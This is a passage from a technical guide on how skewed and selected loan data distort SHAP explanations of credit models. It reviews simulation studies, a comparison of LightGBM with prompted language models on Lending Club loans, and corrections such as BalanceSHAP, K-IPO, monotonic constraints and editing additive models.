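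If several good models give a feature's effect the same direction, that direction is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, depends on the dataset. If all the models learned only from accepted loans, they could all associate low income with lower risk because the approval rule reversed the pattern in those loans. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable, so the comparison needs repeating on resampled loans.

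### Whether explanations recover known effects

With simulated data, researchers know the true effects and can check how often explanations find them. In a September 2024 version of their study of business research, which used different scores from those described earlier, Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features. They used a linear approval rule in which credit score mattered most and sex had no effect. They then trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86 per cent accuracy, and explained its predictions for 100 applicants.

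Three scores measured how well the SHAP explanations matched the features' true effects. Directionality is how often a feature's SHAP value has the same sign as its true effect. Concordance is the correlation between the ranking by SHAP value and the ranking by true effect. Relevance is the share of the features with the largest true effects that SHAP also ranks at the top. SHAP did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance. In another 100 simulated datasets, with independent features and no noise in the outcome, SHAP's directionality was generally below 50 per cent when there were more than 20 features.

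Wang and colleagues explain that much of this failure arises because the sign of a SHAP value also depends on whether the applicant is above or below the average. If a feature is distributed symmetrically, half the signs will disagree even when SHAP explains the true formula. The directionality score therefore tests a common misreading of individual SHAP values, not the direction shown by the colours in a beeswarm plot.

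The proposed remedy is to divide each SHAP value by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In the first section's example, an applicant with 2 years in the job, against an average of 5, had a SHAP value of +0.3. Dividing by −3 gives −0.10, which is the model's coefficient. In the simulated loan data, this correction raised the average concordance from near 0 to about 0.6.

The correction can fail on skewed data because Wang and colleagues take the average from the training data. The earlier applicant with a card utilisation of 0.5 had a SHAP value of +0.46 against a background averaging 0.04. If the lender had balanced its training data, the training average would be 1. The correction would then divide 0.46 by −0.5 (0.5 − 1) and give −0.92, although the coefficient is +1. The analyst needs to use the average of the background data instead. Dividing also doesn't correct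 for interactions. For a new customer with three enquiries, it gives about −0.06 per enquiry, while the model's log-odds for her rise by 0.2 per enquiry.

With the correction in place, Wang and colleagues looked for other causes of misalignment. Explanations matched the true effects better when the network predicted better, but some directions were still wrong even when it predicted almost perfectly. Correlated features also worsened the match. When being married made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner, SHAP almost never gave marriage the right sign. This may be partly due to the definition of a true effect, which included the benefit that marriage brings through the cosigner. A version of SHAP that fills in features independently would credit that benefit to the cosigner.

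A network with two hidden units predicted nearly as well as one with 100, and its explanations were closer to the true effects. Averaging the explanations of ten networks improved LIME but made no significant difference to SHAP.

Wang and colleagues then tried the correction on real home-loan applications from Boston, taking the coefficients of a published logistic regression as the true effects. SHAP's directionality improved significantly for 10 of the 12 features. However, the regression was fitted to that same dataset, so the result shows agreement between two models of the same sample. If selection had reversed a pattern in the data, both models could have learned the reversed pattern.

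The study did not test skewed samples, so its results probably describe a favourable case for lenders. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use explanations only to form hypotheses, and then to test those hypotheses by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find promising features and a separate causal method to estimate their effects.

### Scoring the data and the model separately

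An explanation can miss the true effects because it misrepresents the model or because the model learned something else. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, try to tell these cases apart by comparing each explanation with both the features that determined the simulated outcome and the features that the trained model ranks highest.

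They run the explainer 50 times on one case and count how often its top three features are exactly those in the reference set $h$. If $\hat p$ is that share of runs and $p_0$ is the probability assigned to $h$ beforehand, the weight of evidence is

$$\mathrm{WoE}=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For a set of three features, they take $p_0$ to be 1/8. If 40 of the 50 runs return the right three, the weight of evidence is log 4 + log 7, or about 3.3. The weight is infinite if every run returns them and minus infinity if none does.

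Random guessing would score about −2.8, not zero, because ten features can form 120 different sets of three, and an explainer that chose at random would pick the right set in one run out of 120 on average.

In the main experiment, three features determined the class, and seven others were mixtures of those three plus noise. A random forest was trained on all ten. With little noise, LIME's explanations agreed much more with the forest than with the true features, because the forest was relying on the mixtures. As the noise grew, the mixtures became less useful, the forest relied more on the true features, and the two levels of agreement converged.

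At intermediate noise levels, LIME's explanations agreed more with the true features than with the forest. An analyst who knew only the true features would have trusted them, even though they described the forest badly. Conti and colleagues suggest that LIME was averaging over too wide a neighbourhood around each case. Narrowing the neighbourhood brought the two agreement scores closer together.

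The evidence on SHAP is weaker. Its values hardly varied between runs, so most scores were plus or minus infinity. Conti and colleagues omit the plots and report only that SHAP followed the same trend as the noise increased. The experiment also tests which features matter, but not whether they raise or lower the prediction, and it does not vary the class mix.

### Loans from outside the sample

A lender does not know the true effects, but it can look for the pattern in loans that the model never used. In the earlier enquiries example, the model gave existing customers a lower risk if they had recently applied for credit elsewhere. These invented default rates for existing customers suggest why:

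| Existing customers | No enquiries | One or more enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans, training years | 1.1% of 40,000 | 0.7% of 30,000 |
| Accepted loans, following year | 1.2% of 20,000 | 0.8% of 15,000 |
| Applicants accepted at random | 2.0% of 1,000 | 4.0% of 1,000 |

The pattern persists in the following year, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the training sample or a feature of one phase of the economy. Selection could still explain it, because the later borrowers passed the same approval rule. A later period is a better test of selection if the lender changed its rule in between. If the lender had begun to accept more people with enquiries and the pattern had weakened, selection would be a likely cause. The two periods are comparable only once the newer loans have had as long to default as the older ones.

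Among applicants accepted at random, those with enquiries default twice as often. The approval rule had probably let through only the safest applicants with enquiries. The 105,000 ordinary loans could not show this, but the 2,000 random approvals include only 60 defaults. The difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. If the random approvals had shown the same pattern as the accepted loans, selection by this lender would be unlikely to explain it. Even then, applying elsewhere might not itself make customers safer, because those who do so may differ in other ways.

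Random approvals are expensive, and few lenders have them. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kozodoi and colleagues used loan data in which random approvals made up only about one in thirty applications. Kozodoi and colleagues also propose a Bayesian method for estimating how a scorecard would perform on all applicants. They found it more promising than reject inference, and their results suggest that using it to set the acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8 per cent. The method assesses the whole scorecard, so it would not show whether one feature has the wrong direction.

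A table of default rates needs no model or explainer, so neither can have produced the pattern in it. But the table compares groups that may differ in other features, and how the analyst divides the loans can change the pattern. If the table for the training years combined existing and new customers, the default rate would be 1.2 per cent without enquiries and 2.5 per cent with them. This would hide the lower default rate among existing customers with enquiries, because new customers make more enquiries and default more often. Dividing the loans by every relevant feature would soon leave too few defaults in each group.

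An additive model, with one curve per feature as in the pneumonia study, can take several features into account, and the analyst can read each feature's direction from its curve without an explainer. If an additive model fitted to the accepted loans shows the same direction as the boosted trees, the trees are probably not responsible for the pattern. Selection could still be responsible, since both models learned from the same loans.

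If the two models disagree, the feature may interact with another one. A logistic regression on customer type and enquiries, with a single slope for enquiries, would estimate that each enquiry raises the log-odds by about 0.08, whereas the SHAP plot suggested that enquiries lower risk for nearly everyone. Allowing a separate slope for each customer type recovers the opposite effects in the two groups. The lender could also fit an additive model to the random approvals, but with only 60 defaults, the model should include little besides enquiries and the main features in the lender's approval rule.

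## A loan case: trained models and untrained language models compared

When a SHAP summary shows a feature affecting predictions in an unexpected direction, an analyst may want to compare the classifier with a model that wasn't trained on the lender's skewed data. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, seems suitable. Because it has already been trained on vast amounts of text, the analyst can list a borrower's details in a prompt and ask for a probability of repayment without training it on any loans.

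### A reversed interest rate

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compares three such models with LightGBM on about 396,000 Lending Club loans issued between 2007 and 2016. Borrowers had repaid 80 per cent of the loans. The researchers dropped five features, including the issue date, and kept 21, none of which is a payment or recovery figure like those that leaked the outcome in the earlier Lending Club example.

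LightGBM was trained on 80 per cent of the loans. It could add up to 10,000 trees, each making a small correction, with at least 50 loans in each leaf. Training stopped when performance on validation data had not improved for 100 rounds. The paper mentions no resampling or class weights, so LightGBM presumably learned from the original mix of defaults and non-defaults, with roughly 60,000 defaults.

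The language models were small open versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024. Each prompt gave the name and value of every feature, included no example loans, and asked for the probability that the loan would be "Fully Paid". LightGBM gave a repaid loan a higher score than a defaulted one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for the language models.

Computing SHAP values for a language model takes a lot of computation because every change to a borrower's features requires another prompt. The researchers therefore explained only 250 test loans. They used four random orderings of the features and condensed the background data into five representative rows. Each loan still required about 440 model calls.

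The summary plots disagreed about two features:

| Feature | LightGBM | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rate | Repayment more likely | Repayment less likely in all three |
| Higher debt-to-income ratio | Repayment less likely | Less likely in Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's SHAP values turned positive at high ratios |

The paper also plots sub-grade, Lending Club's risk rating from A1 (safest) to G5. All four models predicted less repayment for worse sub-grades, so the direction of this feature's effect is not reversed.

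Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so the language models' direction for the interest rate is the financially sensible one. It also matches the raw data. Serrano-Cinca, Gutiérrez-Nieto and López-Palacios (2015) studied 24,449 Lending Club loans in *Determinants of Default in P2P Lending* and found an average rate of 12.3 per cent on loans that defaulted and 10.8 per cent on the others. Defaulters also had slightly higher debt-to-income ratios, so Gemma alone has a direction for that feature that doesn't match the data.

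AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the language models rely on internal representations and "latent financial priors" that go beyond the data. This may explain why those models behave sensibly, but not why LightGBM links high interest rates to repayment.

### Repaid or defaulted

In these plots a positive SHAP value means that repayment is more likely, whereas most credit models predict default. LightGBM's dots for high interest rates are on the right, so high rates raise its predicted chance of repayment, which is counterintuitive. The language models' plots are closer to what one would expect. A reader who assumes the usual coding will think that LightGBM's plot makes sense and that the language models' plots are counterintuitive.

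The mistake is easy to make. AlMarri and colleagues themselves describe sub-grade as negatively correlated with default risk, in the same sentence that gives A1 as the lowest risk and G5 as the highest. On that scale, sub-grade is positively correlated with default and negatively correlated with repayment. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues also code a loan that did not default as 1, so a negative coefficient in their regressions means more default.

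However, a swapped class cannot explain the disagreement over interest rates. If LightGBM's plot had shown the loan-default class by mistake, every feature's effect would have been reversed, but sub-grade's effect has the same direction in all four models.

### Agreement on three tasks

In a second paper, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues compared LightGBM with four small language models on three tasks. They again explained 250 cases per task, using five background centroids (the representative rows) and four permutations (the orderings), and analysed only the numeric features. The last column gives the share of features whose SHAP sign matched LightGBM's, averaged over the four language models.

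| Task | Positive class | Share positive | Same direction as LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,027 Polish companies | Bankrupt within a year | 3.9% | 55.0% |
| 79,206 Lending Club loans | Repaid | 80.3% | 60.4% |
| 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong | Licence not renewed within a month | 2.1% | 58.3% |

Guessing each feature's direction at random would give 50 per cent agreement. The paper concludes that the language models classify very differently from LightGBM, but some of the disagreement may have more ordinary causes. The language models predicted poorly, and on the licence task two of them ranked cases slightly worse than guessing would, so there is little reason to expect their directions to be right. The paper also doesn't describe how LightGBM was trained, and with only 271 bankruptcies in the data, LightGBM's explanations might change with another sample.

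It is also unclear how the researchers reduced 250 SHAP values to one sign per feature. If they averaged the values, the sign does not show the direction of the effect. The three agreement rates show no clear relation to class imbalance, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that comparing them could not isolate one.

### What the feature names contribute

AlMarri and colleagues also prompted the language models to label each feature's impact as positive, neutral or negative, and compared these self-explanations with the models' SHAP values. For SHAP, they took the direction from the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33 per cent expected from random answers. Qwen and Mistral both labelled their most important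 bankruptcy feature "positive", although its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature's value rose.

The researchers suggest that the self-explanations follow "lexical priors", meaning associations with words such as "cash", "profit" or "liabilities" in the feature names. The choice of positive class may add to the problem. In the bankruptcy task, "positive" should mean that a feature makes bankruptcy more likely, but a language model might label high profits positive because they are good for the company. The researchers propose replacing the names with neutral codes but did not test this.

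Newer experiments show that variable names can influence a model's predictions as well as its self-explanations. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five larger language models tasks based on physical formulas. Two inputs had the same value in every example, so the models could distinguish them only by name. The models predicted the relation that the names suggested, and swapping the names reversed it. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples.

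These tasks involved predicting quantities, not loan defaults, but they suggest how an untrained model could get the interest rate right. The phrase "interest rate" is associated with risk, and the prompt contains no loans that could contradict that association. Neutral names would help test this explanation, though not conclusively. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) warns that masking names cannot by itself show that a language model has not memorised the data, and Lending Club's loans have been public for years.

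Knowing which features usually matter is also different from knowing how a particular model uses them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested whether GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reproduce the SHAP rankings of fitted credit models. Even with worked examples, the rank correlation between their rankings and the SHAP ranking of a logistic regression stayed below 0.4 (1 would be a perfect match). The examples helped less for XGBoost.

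### What could have reversed LightGBM's direction

Only LightGBM learned from the loan file, so the file's class mix and selection of loans could have changed what it learned. They could affect the language models only through the loans used as background and the loans being explained.

Class mix is unlikely to be the cause. One default for every four repaid loans is a mild imbalance, and 60,000 defaults are plenty for estimating the effect of a leading feature. Neither study rules out class mix, though, because neither trained LightGBM on data with different ratios of defaults to repaid loans, as the crossed design would require.

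Correlated features are a much stronger candidate. In a 2014 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Lending Club listed the interest rate for each of its 35 sub-grades, from 6.03 per cent for A1 to 26.06 per cent for G5. Serrano-Cinca and colleagues found a correlation of −0.969 between sub-grade and interest rate, with safer sub-grades numbered higher. The LightGBM model used both features, as well as the monthly instalment, which depends on the rate.

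In an invented model, each step down in sub-grade lowers the log-odds of repayment by 0.08, and each percentage point of interest raises them by 0.05. A G5 loan is 34 sub-grades below an A1 loan, which lowers its log-odds by 2.7, and its interest rate is 20 points higher, which raises them by 1.0. The model therefore gives the G5 loan a much lower chance of repayment, even though its SHAP summary correctly shows a positive effect of the interest rate.

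A similar reversal occurred, without SHAP, in a logistic regression that Serrano-Cinca and colleagues fitted to 274 Lending Club loans. In their larger sample, defaulters had larger loans and higher yearly instalments relative to their income. The two ratios had a correlation of 0.985. When both entered the regression, a higher loan ratio still appeared to make repayment less likely, as expected, but a higher instalment ratio appeared to make it more likely. For a typical three-year loan, the two coefficients together still imply that a larger loan lowers the chance of repayment.

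LightGBM may also have used the interest rate as a clue to when a loan was issued. Lending Club revised its rates from time to time, and by 2015 an A1 loan cost 5.32 per cent and a G5 loan 28.99 per cent. Among loans with the same sub-grade, the rate therefore depends on the issue date. AlMarri and colleagues removed that date to avoid what they call temporal bias, but the rate may have brought some of it back. If rates happened to be higher in periods with fewer defaults, LightGBM could have learned to associate a higher rate with repayment, though nobody has tested this on their model.

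Selection is another possible explanation. Lending Club required a credit score of at least 660 and a debt-to-income ratio, excluding mortgages, below 35 per cent. The credit score is not among LightGBM's 21 features, although sub-grade partly reflects it. The file also seems to omit unfinished loans, since every loan is labelled either repaid or charged off. *Objective Bayesian Inference in Probit Models with Intrinsic Priors Using Variational Approximations* describes the same restriction in its Lending Club data. In that case, the file includes recent loans only if they ended early. Borrowers could prepay without a penalty, and those with high rates had the most reason to refinance, so recent high-rate loans may look safer than they were.

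Explainer noise is the remaining candidate. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that their SHAP values may depend on the background and the number of permutations, and that they did not vary either. Random orderings alone would probably not reverse a consistent trend across 250 loans, but all the loans share the same five background rows. Mixing values from those rows into a loan can also produce impossible combinations, such as an A1 loan at 25 per cent interest. Explaining LightGBM again with the exact tree algorithm and a larger background would take little compute, but it would not remove these impossible combinations.

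The studies thus rule out only the swapped class as a cause. Gemma's odd response to debt has fewer possible causes, because Gemma was not trained on the loan data. The response may come from the model itself, the explainer's settings or the wording of the prompt.

### Plausibility and the deciding test

The three language models' agreement about interest rates is weaker support than it may seem, because they learned from overlapping kinds of text, in which high rates and risky borrowers often appear together. Like a credit officer's expectation, their agreement is a good reason to investigate LightGBM and may well be right about borrowers in general, but it is not evidence about what LightGBM computes. In the invented model, the language models' direction would match the raw default rates, while the SHAP summary would show the opposite direction and be faithful to the model.

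Changing only the interest rate of real loans, as in the earlier test for enquiries, would show whether LightGBM's predicted log-odds of repayment rise or fall with the rate. The changes should stay within the rates that Lending Club charged for each sub-grade. If the log-odds rise with the rate for most loans, the SHAP direction correctly describes the model, however strange it looks. If they fall, the SHAP summary misrepresents how LightGBM treats realistic loans, and the background data are the first thing to check.

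The analyst should then repeat the test with the monthly instalment recalculated for each new rate. Holding the instalment fixed suits a comparison with SHAP, which scores each input separately, but a real borrower who pays a higher rate on the same loan also pays a higher instalment. LightGBM might predict more repayment when the instalment is fixed and less when it is recalculated.

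## Corrections for skewed data and what they change

A lender that has traced an odd pattern in a SHAP summary to skewed data can change the explanation, the training data or the model. Changing only the explanation leaves every prediction as it was, so the lender still accepts and rejects the same people. Changing the data or the model also alters the predictions, but it can move the pattern to another feature.

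### Balancing the cases that SHAP uses

BalanceSHAP corrects only the explanation. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, using the records of 44,918 intensive-care patients, of whom 8.8 per cent died in hospital. They trained a neural network to predict death from 21 features, such as age and oxygen saturation. The network's AUC, the probability that a patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than one who survived, was 0.827.

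Liu and colleagues argue that a background with few deaths sets a low baseline, which probably exaggerates the SHAP values of patients who died. They also worry that survivors dominate the plot if they make up most of the explained cases. They therefore raised the share of deaths to 50 per cent in both the background and the explained cases. For the explained cases, they kept every patient who died and only some of the survivors. They grouped survivors into three clusters of similar patients and aimed to draw the same number from each. This reduced the explained cases from 8,982 to 1,579 and the computing time from 17 minutes to under 4.

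In the original beeswarm plot, Liu and colleagues marked 14 dots as "abnormal" because they went against the trend for their feature. One, for example, did not fit the general pattern of old age raising the predicted risk of death. Balancing the background data corrected 11 of the 14. They report that balancing the explained cases corrected two more.

A patient's SHAP values depend on the model, the patient and the background data. That step changed none of these, so the last two apparent corrections cannot reflect changes in SHAP values. The two dots must have disappeared because they belonged to discarded survivors, or changed colour because the plot sets its colour scale from the cases it shows.

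The background affects SHAP values, but in a model without interactions it moves every dot in a row by the same amount, so it cannot bring a stray dot back to the trend. The 11 stray dots must therefore have come from interactions or from errors in Deep SHAP, the approximation for neural networks used to calculate the values. Dots that strayed because of interactions would reflect the network's real behaviour, but if the cause was calculation error, another background with 8.8 per cent deaths might have removed them just as well.

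Some of the abnormal dots were probably errors. Liu and colleagues marked only five when they explained the same network with a different approximation, Gradient SHAP. Drawing several background samples with the same share of deaths would have shown how much the abnormal dots varied by chance.

Only one dot remained after every adjustment, and it represented a patient with a very high chloride level. When Liu and colleagues replaced that level with the one from the most similar patient, the SHAP value became negative, as it was for other patients with high chloride. They conclude that this patient was a genuine outlier. They do not describe running this test on the other 13 dots.

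### Smoother plots and better refitted models

Liu and colleagues also tested the ranking of the features. They trained new networks on only the top-ranked features, from the top 3 to the top 20, and compared the AUC:

| Features kept | Ranking from original mix | Ranking from balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
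| 13 | 0.827 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The gain was at most 0.014, about half the width of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the full network's AUC (0.027). The gain disappeared in longer lists, which contain nearly the same features whatever the ranking. It also did not grow steadily with the share of deaths. With 20, 30 or 40 per cent deaths, the top four features did no better than those from the original ranking.

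The data split may also be flawed. The explained cases were supposed to come from a validation set holding a tenth of the patients, but there were 8,982 of them, which is a fifth of the patients and matches the stated size of the test set. If the explained cases came from the test set, the researchers used the same patients to choose the features and to evaluate that choice.

Even a large gain would not have shown that the balanced ranking was more faithful to the original network, because refitting tests whether the chosen features predict death, not whether the original network used them. An analyst could rank features by how well they predict death without looking at the network, and that ranking might well score highest on this test. In the earlier bankruptcy model, a faithful ranking puts the debt ratio last because the model doesn't use it, even though the ratio carries information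 about bankruptcy.

A smooth SHAP plot is no better as evidence than a scattered one. In the enquiries example, a single trend would have hidden the opposite responses for new and existing customers. To find out whether a stray dot is an error, the analyst has to change that patient's feature value and see how the network's output changes.

Liu and colleagues explained a single network on a single dataset, as they acknowledge, and independent replications seem to be lacking.

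### Weighting the explained cases to match the applicants

If the explained cases have a different mix from the applicants a lender will score, the lender can weight them. Let $w_i$ be the share of case $i$'s group among the expected applicants, divided by the group's share among the explained cases. The importance of feature $j$ is then

$$I_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the feature's SHAP value for case $i$. In the earlier example of the past-default flag, the mean absolute SHAP value was 0.10 when 2 per cent of the explained cases were defaulters and 0.65 when half were. Giving each defaulter in the balanced set a weight of 0.04 and each non-defaulter 1.96 brings 0.65 back to 0.10.

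Lenders don't yet know which future applicants will default, so they have to base the weights for them on features. Suppose the lender with the enquiries model expects its share of new customers to rise from 30 to 60 per cent. Weighting the explained cases to match lowers the mean absolute SHAP value of enquiries from 0.17 to 0.14, because enquiries have smaller SHAP values for new customers. Each case's SHAP values, and so its dots on the plot, stay the same. If the lender also weights the background this way, the SHAP values change, and each enquiry adds 0.08 to a new customer's SHAP value instead of subtracting 0.01.

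Weighting cannot represent a group with no cases, such as the low earners without a guarantee whom the lender never accepted. But SHAP does not require repayment outcomes, so a lender that kept the details of rejected applications can compute SHAP values for those too. The summary will then show how the model treats such applicants, although its training data included no outcomes for them.

### Oversampling that keeps the ranking

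Synthetic defaulters can change which features rank as most important. *K-IPO* (Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues, July 2026) tries to prevent this by discarding synthetic cases that change the ranking.

Their method first ranks the features in the original data by ANOVA F-score. For each feature, this score compares the variation between the class averages with the variation inside the classes. A generator such as SMOTE then produces a block of synthetic minority cases. The program adds the block provisionally, ranks the features again and measures the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

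$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number in the opposite order. If $\tau$ reaches a chosen threshold, the program keeps the block. Otherwise it cuts the block into smaller chunks and tests them one by one, and after too many rejections it generates a new block. With ten features there are 45 pairs, so a threshold of 0.7 allows at most six to be in the opposite order. The user can also require the top features to keep their exact order.

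Tyrovolas and colleagues compared K-IPO with five other generators on 20 datasets, using a random forest, a neural network and an additive neural model. K-IPO had the best or joint best $\tau$ on all 20. On data about bank customers who left, its $\tau$ was 0.95, against 0.77 for the SMOTE variant. K-IPO also won most often on each predictive measure, with nine datasets. It took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 for SMOTE.

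The result for $\tau$ is almost automatic, because the program accepts cases only if they keep $\tau$ high. K-IPO came first on 15 datasets by another measure, which compared the models' top features with those picked by seven statistical filters. The filters use the data and not the models, so this measure does not test faithfulness. Tyrovolas and colleagues also tuned K-IPO for each dataset but ran its competitors on default settings.

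The test set for the bank customers may also have contained synthetic cases, although the paper describes the test data as untouched. K-IPO's F1 score was 0.90, and the correlation between predicted and actual classes was 0.83. One case in ten in that dataset is positive, so the two figures should lie within about 0.02 of each other. A gap of 0.07 would be expected if the test set were roughly balanced.

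If the original ranking is an artefact, K-IPO preserves it. In a sample of accepted loans, the approval rule can make income seem more or less important than it is, and K-IPO would reject synthetic cases that moved income towards its correct rank. When there are few defaulters, the ranking may also arise by chance, and K-IPO would preserve that too.

The F-score squares the difference between the class averages, so a feature that raises risk gets the same score as one that lowers it equally. It also scores each feature separately. Company growth would score close to zero if both shrinking and fast-growing companies tended to fail.

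A lender that wants to keep the original SHAP ranking could also skip oversampling. In the June 2026 study of German loans, SMOTE hardly changed the ranking but damaged the predicted probabilities, which K-IPO does not check.

### Forbidding the wrong direction

A monotonic constraint limits how the model's output can respond to a feature. Under an increasing constraint on debt, as defined in Federated XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, predicted risk never falls when debt rises and every other feature stays the same. Boosted-tree programs enforce this while building each tree by rejecting any split that would give the higher-debt branch a lower predicted risk and by limiting the values that later splits can produce.

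The constraint that the model's output cannot fall as debt rises carries over to debt's SHAP values if the explainer fills in absent features independently of the known ones. A borrower's SHAP value for debt is a weighted average of differences, each of which is the average output with her debt filled in minus the average output without it. Only the first of these two averages depends on her debt, and it cannot fall as her debt rises. A beeswarm plot may still show some mixed colours, because borrowers with different debts also differ in other ways.

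Monotonic constraints remove real patterns as readily as false ones. In a simulated example from XGBoost's documentation, the outcome generally rises with one feature but also goes up and down in waves. The constrained model keeps the general trend but loses the waves, even though they are part of the true relationship in the simulation.

Monotonic constraints can also push an artefact into another feature. In *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion, Garve asked the developers of InterpretML, a program for fitting additive models, to add these constraints. The developers replied that models tend to offset them through correlated features. Caruana gave the example of a dataset with two copies of a feature, only one of which is constrained. The model can use the unconstrained copy to undo the constraint's effect.

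In the earlier lending example, the approval rule gave low income a coefficient of −0.43. If the data contained a copy of the income field and only the original had a constraint, the model could give the original a coefficient of +0.50 and the copy −0.93. The SHAP summary would show low income raising risk, as a credit officer expects, but every prediction would stay the same.

Constraining one feature can shift part of its effect to a correlated feature, even if the two are not copies. Suppose 80 per cent of the accepted low earners rent their homes, compared with 30 per cent of the high earners, and that renting makes no difference to default among people with the same income. A logistic regression on both features gives low income a coefficient of −0.43 and renting a coefficient of zero. With a constraint that stops low income from reducing predicted risk, the coefficient for low income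 becomes zero and the one for renting becomes −0.18. The model now predicts lower risk for renters than for owners, because renting had seemed to need no constraint and was left without one.

### What constraints cost in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared boosted trees with and without constraints on five credit datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each pair of models had the same training data, test data and tuning options. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the three programs. (A higher Brier score is worse.)

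| Dataset | Default rate | Features constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish companies | 4.7% | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 22.1% | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| German Credit | 30.0% | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 20.0% | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The loss in performance is small for most of these datasets, but on the Polish bankruptcy data the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare class, also fell by 14 to 16 per cent. Give Me Some Credit has a similar default rate and performance there barely fell, so rare defaults alone do not explain the drop. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained features and the moderate size of the dataset contributed, though five datasets are too few to separate the causes. The Polish test set contained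 only about 150 bankruptcies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Koklev left features unconstrained when the evidence about their direction was mixed. A lender that constrains a feature because its own data show the wrong direction may lose more predictive performance than Koklev's models did.

The constraint's measured loss in performance may also be partly an artifact of the test set. If selection has reversed a pattern, a model that learned the reversal will do better on a test set of accepted loans than a model constrained not to learn it. Lenders could approve some applicants at random to test whether the constrained model is in fact better for ordinary applicants.

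### Editing an additive model

An additive model, like the one in the pneumonia study, adds up one curve per feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) notes that this form lets a user edit one curve without changing the others. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for making such edits on screen. In its example, doctors redraw the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia so that it rises gradually between ages 81 and 87. The tool recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, shows which patients the edit affects, and keeps a history so that users can record their reasons and undo changes.

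Lenders may give up little accuracy by choosing an additive model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found an AUC of 0.674 for an additive model on Lending Club loans and 0.669 for XGBoost. Adding features beyond the ten most important of the 87 brought no substantial improvement.

They also object to the term for loan amount and income, one of the pair terms that additive models can include to adjust the separate effects of two features. They take it to mean that people with small loans and high incomes default more than people with large loans and low incomes. But the pair term has to be added to the separate effects, which pointed in the expected directions. If a small loan and a high income each subtract 0.3 from the log-odds and the pair term adds 0.1, the total change is −0.5. Dropping all the pair terms is still reasonable here,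 because including nine of them improved the F1 score by at most 0.4 per cent.

InterpretML's developers make a finished curve monotonic with isotonic regression, which replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their weighted average. Suppose the curve for debt is at 0.4 for a group of 300 borrowers and at 0.2 for the 100 borrowers in the next group up. Both groups get 0.35. The curve's average height stays the same, and because nobody refits the model, the other curves can't change to make up for the pattern that was removed.

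Garve thought it made more sense to enforce the direction during fitting, when the other features can still adjust, because a later edit only alters the finished model's output. That adjustment is useful if the constraint is right and the features carry separate information, but harmful if the other features let the artefact back in. The developers later added constraints, but they still recommend editing in almost all cases, unless the user is certain that the true relation is monotonic. Garve's discussion also includes a lender's reason for wanting constraints on every feature, which is that a U-shaped curve might require it to tell applicants that their debt was both too high and too low. Caruana agreed that constraints during fitting work best when every feature needs one.

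Editing one feature's curve does not remove the part of an artefact that is carried by correlated features. When Garve fitted an additive model to data with two copies of a feature, the model split the effect equally between them. If a model split an effect the same way between two income fields, flattening one curve would remove only half of the −0.43. A pairwise term that includes the edited feature can also reintroduce an effect in the wrong direction.

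### Matching the correction to the problem

The table lists what each correction does. None of them supplies the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, which reject inference can only estimate.

| Correction | Problem it addresses | What it leaves untouched | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the background and explained cases (BalanceSHAP) | The common class dominates the reference and the plot | The model and every pattern it learned | Draw several backgrounds with each mix; change the feature in cases with stray dots and watch the output |
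| Weighting the explained cases | The explained cases differ from the expected applicants | The model, each SHAP value, and groups with no cases | Compare the result with a random sample of recent applications |
| K-IPO | Synthetic cases reorder the features | The direction of effects, the calibration of probabilities, and artefacts in the original sample | Train a model without oversampling and explain both on the same real cases |
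| Monotonic constraint | Predicted risk moves the wrong way for one feature | Artefacts carried by correlated features | Compare the summaries before and after; change correlated features together |
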